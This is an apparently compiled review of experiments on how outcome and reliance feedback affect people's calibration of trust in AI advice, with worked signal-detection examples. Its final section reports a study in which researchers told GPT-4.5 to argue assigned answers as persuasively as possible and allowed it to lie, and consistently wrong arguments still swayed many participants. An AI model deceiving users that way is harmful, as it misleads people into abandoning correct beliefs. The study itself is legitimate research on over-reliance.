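# Outcome and reliance feedback for calibrating trust in AI advice

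## What counts as relying on AI advice well, and what can feedback tell a user?

People can learn from their own use of AI advice through outcome feedback, which gives them the right answer after they have decided, or reliance feedback, which describes how they used the AI. Reliance feedback might show which wrong recommendations they followed, which right ones they rejected, or how much they leaned on the AI overall. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study both kinds because people who decide with an AI's help, such as a dermatologist looking at a mole, a loan officer, or someone pricing a used car, tend to follow some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones. Feedback ought to reduce both mistakes, but whether it does depends partly on what counts as using advice well, and researchers have not agreed on that. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments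 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found the measures still fragmented.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust, following Lee and See (2004), as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which can be to follow a recommendation (adherence) or decide against it (override). A client may distrust a bank adviser but still take the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular tip. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) adds that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

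Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes an AI to be and how reliable it is. Someone who correctly believes that an AI is right 80 times in 100 has well-calibrated trust, but they still don't know which 20 recommendations are wrong, and they can easily act on their belief badly. Suppose they decide to follow the AI 80% of the time because it is right 80% of the time, and pick the cases at random. If each case has two options, they will be right in 68 cases out of 100 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), 12 fewer than if they had followed every recommendation.

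### The usual experiment

In most experiments, the participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's recommendation and gives a final answer. The experimenter may then reveal the truth. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies used this sequence. It comes from older research on human advice, where psychologists call the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor".

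Schemmer and colleagues argue that researchers need a participant's first answer to distinguish someone who took the advice from someone who would have given the same answer anyway. For example, consider a participant in a two-option task who never looks at the AI's recommendations and is right in 70% of cases, whether the AI is right or wrong. This participant will agree with 56 of 80 right recommendations and only 6 of 20 wrong ones, and so will seem fairly good at telling right advice from wrong.

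Schoeffer and colleagues point out, however, that in many real jobs nobody commits to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and that people who do may anchor on their first answer. They therefore study a design that shows the recommendation from the start. Both designs are legitimate, but their numbers mean different things.

### Four possible results, and why one number is not enough

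Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones. Rejecting a correct recommendation is underreliance, and following a wrong one is overreliance. When there are only two options, a person's final decision is correct exactly when they rely appropriately, so their final accuracy equals their share of appropriate reliance.

An AI advises four people on the same 100 two-option cases and is right in 80. Anna follows every recommendation. Ben follows 68 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Carla follows 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. David ignores the AI.

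| | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, overridden | Adherence rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Ben | 68 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 76% | 80 |
| Carla | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 74 |
| David | 56 | 24 | 6 | 14 | 62% | 70 |

Anna and Ben have the same accuracy but different problems. Anna's 20 mistakes are all overreliance. Ben catches 12 of the AI's errors but loses that gain by rejecting 12 correct recommendations. A researcher who looked only at their scores would have no reason to give them different feedback.

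The adherence rate alone is no better. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the range of accuracy possible at any given rate. In their example, the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and the person follows 7 recommendations. The person's accuracy can then range from 40%, if they override three right recommendations, to 100%, if they override exactly the three wrong ones. Ben follows 76% of recommendations from an AI that is right 80% of the time, so by their formula he could make between 56 and 96 correct decisions out of 100. If he had chosen which 76 to follow at random, he could expect about 66.

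Schoeffer and colleagues also use "under-reliance" and "over-reliance" for totals. In this sense, a person under-relies if they follow a smaller share of recommendations than the share that is right. Ben under-relies by four percentage points on this measure, which doesn't show that he both rejected right recommendations and followed wrong ones. Most experimenters use the case-by-case meaning, which is more informative for feedback.

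If researchers have people's answers from before they saw the AI's advice, they can use a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. When the two agreed, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls the two resulting rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

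Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated rates of this kind across 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and rearrest predictions. People took up right advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%, so they mostly kept their own answers. Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In one by Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 people accepted 85.5% of right and 45.2% of wrong recommendations. But those percentages include cases in which the participant already agreed with the AI, so they aren't directly comparable with the 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice accepted in *Beyond AI advice*.

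### Discrimination and willingness to follow

Signal detection theory separates two things that the adherence rate combines. Discrimination is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and willingness to follow is the general readiness to accept the AI's recommendations regardless of their quality.

The calculation starts from the share of right recommendations the person follows (the hit rate, H) and the share of wrong ones they follow (the false alarm rate, F). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

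- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they lean towards following advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. For Ben, H is 0.85 and F is 0.40, so d′ is 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29 and c is −0.39. For Carla, both rates are 0.90, so d′ is 0 and c is −1.28. Anna's rates of 100% have no finite z value, but she plainly does not discriminate between right and wrong advice. David's d′ is 1.05, all of which comes from his knowledge of the task, because a d′ calculated without the person's first answer includes whatever they would have known without advice.

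In Berger and colleagues' model, following advice more often raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if discrimination is poor, but can lower it when the person is more accurate. Carla would gain six points by following everything, without learning anything about individual cases. In one of their datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so taking more of the advice would have helped a lot. For the pooled data, the 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people were both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take it.

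*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between two sources of lost points. Its benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but who chooses when to follow it as well as the available information allows. The person's shortfall from this benchmark is the loss from misjudging cases, and the benchmark's shortfall from an ideal decision-maker without that constraint is the loss from following the AI too much or too little.

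### A better score without better judgement

This distinction matters because an intervention can raise accuracy without changing discrimination. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. A multi-modal AI, which combines several kinds of input, made a recommendation from the photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this recommendation. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a written explanation, or both. No one gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice.

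Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the bare recommendation to 66.9% with everything on display. Participants followed right recommendations more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong ones less often (35.4% against 43.8%). In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) barely rose, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion (c) went from −0.31 to −0.56, meaning that people had become readier to agree with an AI that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues interpret the result similarly.

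The evidence for the individual components is uncertain, since only the explanations passed the preregistered test (p = .025, one-sided) and showing the separate verdicts did not (p = .074). Only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so the experiment could measure changes in overriding wrong advice less precisely than changes in following right advice. Still, there is no evidence in the data that participants got better at spotting errors. On listings where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, displaying both raised adherence to right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants never learned the right answers, so they could not discover this.

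All four groups scored below the AI's own 75%, so they would also have done better by always following its advice. About two thirds of their overrides rejected a correct recommendation.

Peters and Scharlau instructed some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice from a simulated AI. This hardly changed how often people accepted the advice (76.8%, against 77.8% without the instruction). The sceptical group benefited a little less from right recommendations, and its advantage on wrong ones was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants were about equally accurate under different designs, but they required less evidence for their decisions when the system recommended an answer, and expertise did not prevent this.

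### When the answer is a number

Many experiments ask for an estimate, such as a price or a probability, and then adherence is a matter of degree. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a buyer first values a car at €10,000, the AI suggests €14,000 and the buyer settles on €11,000, the weight on the advice is 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the buyer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives values outside 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it.

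Like the adherence rate, the weight of advice does not show whether a person relied on the advice appropriately. It is 0.25 whether the car is worth €13,500 and the buyer should have moved much further toward the advice, or €10,200 and the buyer moved too far. An average of 0.5 can come from a person who always splits the difference or from one who fully adopts the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise. To assess discrimination, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

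### What the different kinds of feedback could teach

The simplest feedback is the right answer after each case. In a two-option task, it shows whether the AI was right and whether the person's first answer was. Over many cases, a user could work out how reliable each of them is, and so whom to follow in general. They might also notice what sort of case the AI gets wrong, but only if its errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern a person could identify, from random ones, which do not. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whoever is more accurate, and seeing more right answers will not improve discrimination. Users also have to keep count themselves, and in real work they may never learn the right answer for a recommendation they overrode (a censored outcome).

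Running scores show users how often they and the AI have each been right, so users don't have to keep count. They could help a user like Carla. If she sees that the AI is right in 80 cases and she is right in 74, she has good reason to stop her blind overrides. They offer Ben much less, because his score equals the AI's. If he concludes that he may as well follow everything, he stays at 80 and no longer catches the 12 errors he was catching. If the person's score is based on final answers, it already includes the AI's help, so users still don't know how good they are alone. A single pair of totals cannot improve discrimination, though separate totals for different types of case might.

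Labels such as "you followed a wrong recommendation" are based on the same information as the right answer, but they also identify the kind of mistake. Ben would get that label 8 times and "you rejected a right recommendation" 12 times, so he would see that he errs both ways. Anna would get 20 labels, all for overreliance. But if the AI's errors were impossible to spot, following it was her best choice each time, and the labels would present bad luck as a fault. If she reacted by overriding one recommendation in ten at random, her reliance would match Carla's and she would lose six points. This is one way accurate feedback might produce algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err even though it does better than the alternative.

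The remaining kind of feedback summarizes a user's habits over a block of cases, and its usefulness depends heavily on the wording. "You followed 76% of the recommendations" doesn't show which of them were right. Ben might compare it with the AI's 80% accuracy, decide that he is close to ideal, and never suspect that he made 20 mistakes. "You followed 8 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 12 of 80 right ones" is far better, because it gives him both of the rates needed to calculate d′ and c. Even so, it is not obvious what he should do with it. He makes more mistakes by rejecting good advice (12 against 8), but he follows bad advice at a higher rate (40% against 15%). If he follows more advice overall, he will reject less of the good but accept more of the bad. To do better than that, he would have to go back to his 20 mistakes and find out what they had in common.

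## Does seeing the right answer after each case improve reliance on a decision aid?

An experiment can test whether seeing the right answers helps only if it shows them to some randomly chosen participants and not others, and gives everyone the same advice. Many experiments instead show everyone the outcome after each case. For example, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested whether extra information about an automated adviser helps people who control uncrewed vehicles, and every participant learned after each trial whether they and the recommendation had been right. The researchers call this a limitation because the feedback may have affected the results and people who do this work may not get it.

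### Feedback made people lean on the AI more

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran the randomized comparison twice, with 800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 on Prolific. Each participant looked at 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each couple was to want a second date. They saw the pair's ages and races, the ratings each had given the other on six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and a score for how similar their interests were. They then went through the same couples again with a machine-learning model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The first two couples were practice. The model was right about 79% of the time on data it had not seen.

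Ahn and colleagues crossed three explanation conditions with two feedback conditions. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, some also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model in general, and some also saw a chart of the factors behind that particular prediction. Half of each group learned after each final answer whether the couple had gone on a second date. Everyone gave all their first estimates before seeing any outcomes, so feedback could affect only how they revised those estimates.

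Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44) and 0.27 in the second (0.10 to 0.44). Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. Only one of those four effects was statistically significant, and it depended on which cases the researchers excluded because the participant's initial estimate was already close to the AI's. Combining explanations with feedback brought no extra benefit.

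Accuracy improved much less. Ahn and colleagues measured it by absolute error, the distance between the final estimate and the outcome (100% for a second date, 0% for none). Feedback significantly reduced this error in the first experiment, by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the second, it reduced the error by about 0.05, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.17 to an increase of 0.06. The researchers had expected accuracy to rise along with trust, since the AI was on average better at the task than the participants.

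### Why accuracy did not keep up

Ahn and colleagues looked for the reason in an exploratory analysis of responses whose weight of advice fell outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Suppose someone first puts a couple's chances at 40% and the AI predicts 70%. If they then raise their estimate to 90%, the weight is 50 ÷ 30 = 1.67 and they have overshot the advice. If they lower it to 30%, the weight is −0.33 and they have moved against the advice. Without feedback, 8.48% of responses overshot the advice and 3.17% moved against it. With feedback, 21.34% overshot it and 6.57% moved against it. The share of responses within the usual range therefore fell from about 88% to 72%.

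The researchers call overshooting "overtrust" and moving against the advice "undertrust". Ahn and colleagues warn that these differ from overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance depends on whether the advice was wrong, while overshooting depends only on how far the person moved. Suppose someone starts at 40% and the advice is 70%. If they move to 90%, they have overshot, but they have done well if the couple did go on a second date. If they move to exactly 70% and there was no second date, they have followed wrong advice with a weight of 1, which counts as neither overtrust nor undertrust. So the percentages do not show that people with feedback followed more wrong advice or rejected more right advice.

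Overshooting didn't always reduce accuracy, either. The improvement over the first estimate kept growing up to a weight of about 2 and shrank only beyond that, while even small moves against the advice made estimates worse. Part of the reason may be the use of absolute error. If a couple's true chance of a second date is 70%, an answer of 100% has a lower expected absolute error (0.30) than an answer of 70% (0.42). On squared error, which determined the participants' bonuses, the 70% answer does better, with an expected error of 0.21 compared with 0.30.

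This suggests an explanation that has little to do with trust. A participant who answers 70% and then learns that the couple did meet again may conclude that they should have said 90%. Such feedback could push answers towards both ends of the scale without participants learning anything about the AI. That would also fit the finding that people with feedback made more very small errors and more very large ones. Ahn and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to overtrust and undertrust, and their data do not clearly favour one explanation over the other.

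Some revisions may also not have been responses to the AI. By the eighth couple, participants with feedback knew how the earlier couples had turned out, and might have revised an estimate because of that. The weight of advice counts any such revision as a reaction to the advice. Among responses with the same weight of advice, people with feedback still reduced their errors slightly more, which hints that feedback did more than move them further toward the advice. They may have been better at judging when to rely on the advice, or they may have learned something about second dates.

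When people with feedback had moved towards an AI prediction that turned out to be worse than their own first estimate, they gave the next prediction less weight, and their next error tended to be larger. People without feedback unsurprisingly did not pull back, since they couldn't know that the advice had hurt them. With ten scored couples and a model that is right 79% of the time, a participant would typically see about two wrong predictions, which is enough to put them off the advice but hardly enough to work out what kind of couple the model gets wrong.

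### When the aid is better or worse than its user

If feedback teaches people how good an aid is, they should use a good aid more and a poor one less. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* by giving some people an aid that was better at the task than they were and others an aid that was worse. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They saw pictures of vertical bars whose length indicated, imperfectly, whether a product was faulty, and had to sort out each product or let it pass. One second after each picture appeared, an automated cue recommended "Sort out" in red or "Pass" in green.

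Wiczorek and Meyer adjusted the difficulty so that students working alone would fall between the two aids. The students reached a d′ of about 1.8, which measures how well they told faulty products from intact ones, not right recommendations from wrong ones. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time, while the weaker one had a d′ of 1.05 and was right 70% of the time.

Every student received feedback during training, first on 60 products they judged alone and then on 80 they judged with the aid. In the 200 aided decisions that followed, half of the students still saw "you were right" or "you were wrong", which reveals the right answer in a two-option task, and the other half saw no feedback. The experiment therefore compares continuing feedback with stopping it, and has no group that never received feedback.

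To measure how much people followed the aid, Wiczorek and Meyer worked out how far each cue shifted a student's threshold for sorting a product out, compared with the threshold the student had used alone. They call the shift after a red cue compliance and the shift after a green cue reliance. The averages for the four groups of 20 were:

| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Weaker aid, feedback | Weaker aid, no feedback |
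|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after red cues | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift after green cues | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Joint d′ of person and aid | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Feedback made people follow the cues more (p < .001). The averages rose for both aids, and there was no significant interaction with the quality of the aid, so the analysis doesn't support Wiczorek and Meyer's claim in their discussion that feedback did not affect behaviour with the weaker aid. Joint performance improved only with the better aid, where d′ rose from 2.00 to 2.48 (p = .009). With the weaker aid it stayed at 1.6, significantly below what the students achieved alone.

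These values correspond to the percentages of right decisions below if people made both kinds of mistake equally often. With the better aid, feedback raised students' accuracy from about 84% to 89%. Following every cue would have given them 90%, so the improvement required no skill at spotting the aid's errors, and they could have got most of it by overriding the aid less often. With the weaker aid, they were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 81% on their own.

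In principle, students with the weaker aid could have done better by using it selectively than by ignoring it, as Wiczorek and Meyer think they should have. If the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own, the ideal strategy would be to follow the cue in close calls and otherwise trust their own eyes. By a standard signal detection calculation, that would give about 84% right decisions with the weaker aid and 92% with the better one. Neither feedback group reached these levels, even after seeing 200 outcomes in addition to the training. In the group with the weaker aid, feedback seems to have increased the use of the cues without showing students when to use them.

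Wiczorek and Meyer expected feedback to raise trust in the better aid, reduce people's overconfidence in themselves, or both. However, trust after the aided decisions depended only on which aid people had used, although the paper's abstract mentions an increase with feedback. Feedback raised confidence with both aids, but the confidence question was about decisions made with the aid's help, so higher ratings may partly reflect confidence in the aid.

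After 80 aided training cases with feedback, and before the main block, students rated their trust in the better aid at 3.35. Their average confidence in their own unaided decisions was 3.48, although the aid was clearly more accurate. Two rating scales may not be directly comparable, but the ratings suggest that seeing the right answers had not convinced students of this. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel that they should use some of its advice and also contribute something themselves, whoever is better at the task.

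### When outcomes are noisy

In the quality-control task, each outcome was fairly strong evidence about the cue, because a cue is either right or wrong. Outcomes are much less informative when the aid forecasts a risk. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, included feedback as one of six conditions in a study of such forecasts. After exclusions, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a criminal defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court if released before trial, and another 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases. The researchers scored each estimate with a version of the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome.

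One group had no aid, and the other five saw a statistical model's forecast. Of those five, the first saw only the forecast, the second saw it already filled in as the default answer, the third gave their own estimate before seeing it, the fourth got an explanation with it, and the fifth, the feedback group, learned what had actually happened after each case. Every aided group except the feedback group reliably did better than the unaided group. Among people judging defendants, the feedback group's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the unaided group. The people who gave their own estimate first did best.

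This doesn't prove that feedback did harm. Testing that requires comparing the feedback group directly with the group that saw the same forecast without outcomes, because two groups can fall on different sides of a significance threshold while hardly differing from each other. A more informative result is that in every condition, including the one with feedback, participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and did not adjust their reliance to the model's performance.

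The models were accurate enough to be useful but far from certain. In pairs where one defendant broke the terms of release and the other did not, the model gave the first a higher risk about 66% of the time; for loans, the figure was 71%. About 30% of released defendants in the full data broke the terms. A forecast of 30% can be exactly right and still look too high when the defendant keeps to the terms, as seven in ten do, and far too low when the defendant breaks them. Forty such outcomes give a person little chance to work out whether the model forecasts better than they do.

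The scoring rule might also explain why the same kind of feedback looks mildly helpful in one study and useless in the other, though this is a guess. If feedback also pushed these participants towards more extreme answers, their Brier scores would have got worse, whereas their absolute error, the measure Ahn and colleagues used, would often have fallen.

### When the aid gets better or worse

In these studies the aid's reliability was constant. Real systems change, for example after an update, and feedback might then be the only way for users to notice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, first studied a changing aid without feedback. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw an automated recommendation and could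 then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50%, which is chance level with two options, to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The researchers excluded people whose first answers were so poor that they probably weren't trying, which left 80 of the original 139.

Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten images, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. But when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer slightly more often as it improved and slightly less often as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own. Participants weren't told any outcomes, but they may have sensed the change by comparing the advice with their own first answers. In conversations with chatbots, by contrast, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even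 When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an adviser's track record made almost no difference to people who got no feedback.

Final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability, and much more closely, but this requires no learning. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time alone and switch to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements, however good the aid is. If the person and the aid make errors independently, the person will be right 62% of the time with the coin-toss aid and 82% with the perfect one.

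Holland and colleagues suspected that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, and that providing it would affect both trust and reliance. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then tested 80 people on a similar task, telling them the true answer after each of 300 images. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one no better than a coin toss, but neither group's trust changed significantly as reliability moved by 50 percentage points, so trust still did not follow reliability. People's confidence in their own abilities did not change either.

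Holland and Neyedli think feedback may have stabilised trust, because trust declined in both groups in an earlier experiment without feedback by Rittenberg and colleagues. That inference is weak, because trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment, where nobody had feedback, and the 2025 experiment had no group without it. The 2025 experiment does show that immediate feedback, even over 300 cases, is not enough to make people's stated trust follow changes in the aid.

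The small changes in reliability may be part of the reason. The aid made only five more or five fewer errors in 50 images from one block to the next, and participants had to notice this while doing a difficult task of their own. Accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, more strongly among people who had started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, meaning that those people judged the aid to be good early on and kept relying on it as it got worse. That is plausible, but the accuracy pattern is only indirect evidence for it, because accuracy would follow reliability even if people relied on the aid at a constant rate.

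### Overrides in the right places

The best example of people overriding an AI well comes from another study in which everyone received feedback. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. They could see an AI's classification for 192 of the photographs and worked alone on the other 64. Each person worked with one of three AIs, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. After each answer, the correct category lit up in blue, and the person's own answer turned red if it was wrong. The AI's predictions stayed on the screen, so participants could compare them with the correct category and their own answer.

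Participants did better with any of the three AIs than without. Even when the AI was less accurate than they were, the two together were more accurate than either alone. Always following that AI would have made participants less accurate than working alone, so they must have been selective to some extent about when to follow it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared participants with an upper bound that counts an image as correct whenever either the person or the AI would have been right, and participants came close to it. On images where they had little confidence in their own answers, which were often hard for the AI too, they also did much better than they would have by always following the AI.

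The researchers give three reasons for this success. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it. Having to state their confidence in each answer may have made them think harder. And feedback after every trial helped them build a good mental model of the AI. Any of these could be right, but every participant received feedback, so the study can't show how much it contributed.

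The AI's confidence display was a fourth source of help. It shaded each category green according to the AI's confidence, so people saw one dark square when confidence was high and several pale ones when it was low. Participants could have used these shades to identify doubtful recommendations without ever learning an outcome, though feedback may still have taught them how much to trust the shading. The 64 unaided images could also have helped, because they gave people feedback on their own ability separately from the AI's.

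### Better discrimination, or only more reliance?

Among the randomised experiments, continued feedback clearly improved performance only when the aid was better than the person and the person was not using it enough. Wiczorek and Meyer's students with the better aid became better at sorting faulty from intact products with its help, but following a good aid more often is enough to explain that. Students with the weaker aid also followed it more often, but their performance did not improve. In both speed-dating experiments, feedback raised the overall weight of advice, but it reliably improved accuracy in only one.

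No randomised comparison here shows that outcome feedback helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Green and Chen came closest to testing this, and their participants failed to match their reliance to the model's performance whether or not they saw outcomes. The image study suggests that feedback would be most likely to help when people know the subject, can judge their own ability, and can see some sign, such as the AI's confidence, of which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

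Knowing what people learn from an outcome would also help. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether someone was over or under 21 with an AI's recommendation and no feedback. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown process behind the recommendations.) The paper proposes telling some groups the true answer, others the AI's accuracy, and others whether their own first judgement and the recommendation were correct. This could separate people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves, and from people who learn both facts but keep their old habits.

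## Does the same feedback work when the adviser is a chatbot that argues its case?

The aids in those experiments gave a prediction or a cue, sometimes with a chart to explain it. A chatbot can also argue and answer objections, so someone who has seen it make mistakes still has to judge its next argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, tests outcome feedback in this situation with four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing the data.

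### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether a bathtub filled to the brim with ice floating in it will overflow when the ice melts (it won't). In a trial run, students got only 47% of the answers right, about what guessing would give.

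Participants then discussed five of these questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues assigned it an answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not tell them that it had been assigned an answer to defend.

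The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. They covered questions the participant had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. An adviser that was always right therefore corrected two confident mistakes, while one that was always wrong supported those mistakes and disputed the two correct answers.

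In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's side.

### Four straight errors, with and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between the always-right and always-wrong groups was significant (p = .005), but the differences between each of these and the half-right group were not (p = .086 and .081).

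The students responded to the track record, but not nearly enough. An adviser that tossed a coin would get all four questions wrong only once in 16 times, so this one's advice was probably worse than chance. Most students still let it change their minds. They also knew something was wrong, because they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only stated trust. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), for example, shows people a chatbot's answer, asks how much they trust the chatbot, reveals whether the answer was correct and asks again. A lower rating after the reveal would not necessarily mean that people would stop following the advice.

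Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback, and the effect of the track record disappeared. The adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students in the three track-record groups. Students estimated that the adviser with a perfect record had made fewer incorrect statements than the others, but this had no visible effect on whom they followed.

Feedback lowered the share persuaded from 89% to 61% when the adviser was always wrong. When the adviser was always right, the share was already 90% without feedback, so it had little room to rise.

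### Why the rates differ so much between experiments

Comparing these percentages with those from the later experiments can be misleading, because Jones and colleagues changed how they chose the fifth question. In the first two experiments, it was one of the questions the participant felt least sure about, with an average initial confidence of 21% and 23%. Someone that unsure might well switch without hearing any argument. The researchers estimate the chance of this as half the difference between 100% and the participant's initial confidence, or about 40% when confidence is 21%. Against that baseline, the 61% who followed an adviser with four straight errors look less gullible, though the rate is still significantly above chance.

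In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded was overrelying on it. The baseline rate of switching answers by chance was about 3%.

The experiment also randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Experiments 1 and 2 had not done this because they took place at different times. For about half of the students, it replaced the conversation with a bare hint that named one answer as correct. It used only advisers that had always been right or always been wrong.

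The table shows the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question in all four experiments.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Initial confidence | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
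| 3: chatbot | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 67% of the students when it had been right every time and 21% when it had been wrong every time. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% when it had been right every time and 48% when it had been wrong every time, but this difference was not significant (p = .35). Experiment 3 thus confirmed that the students needed to see outcomes to respond to the chatbot's track record.

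It also shows a drawback of feedback. The adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, and students who got feedback were less likely to overrely on the bad adviser (21% instead of 48%) but more likely to overrely on the good one (67% instead of 38%). That 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their trust was understandable, since the good adviser had been right all four times before and had corrected them twice.

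Conversations persuaded far more people than bare hints overall (42% against 17%), but the adviser's track record mattered for both. A perfect record raised the persuasion rate from 21% to 67% in conversations and from 6% to 25% for hints. The increase was much larger for conversations in percentage points, but the researchers' model compares odds, which rose roughly eightfold in conversations and fivefold for hints. The difference between these two effects was not significant (p = .57). The simplest interpretation is that students learned whether the adviser's answer was a reliable sign of the truth, much as they would with a warning light, and that argument also made the answer more persuasive.

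### A human adviser gains less from being right

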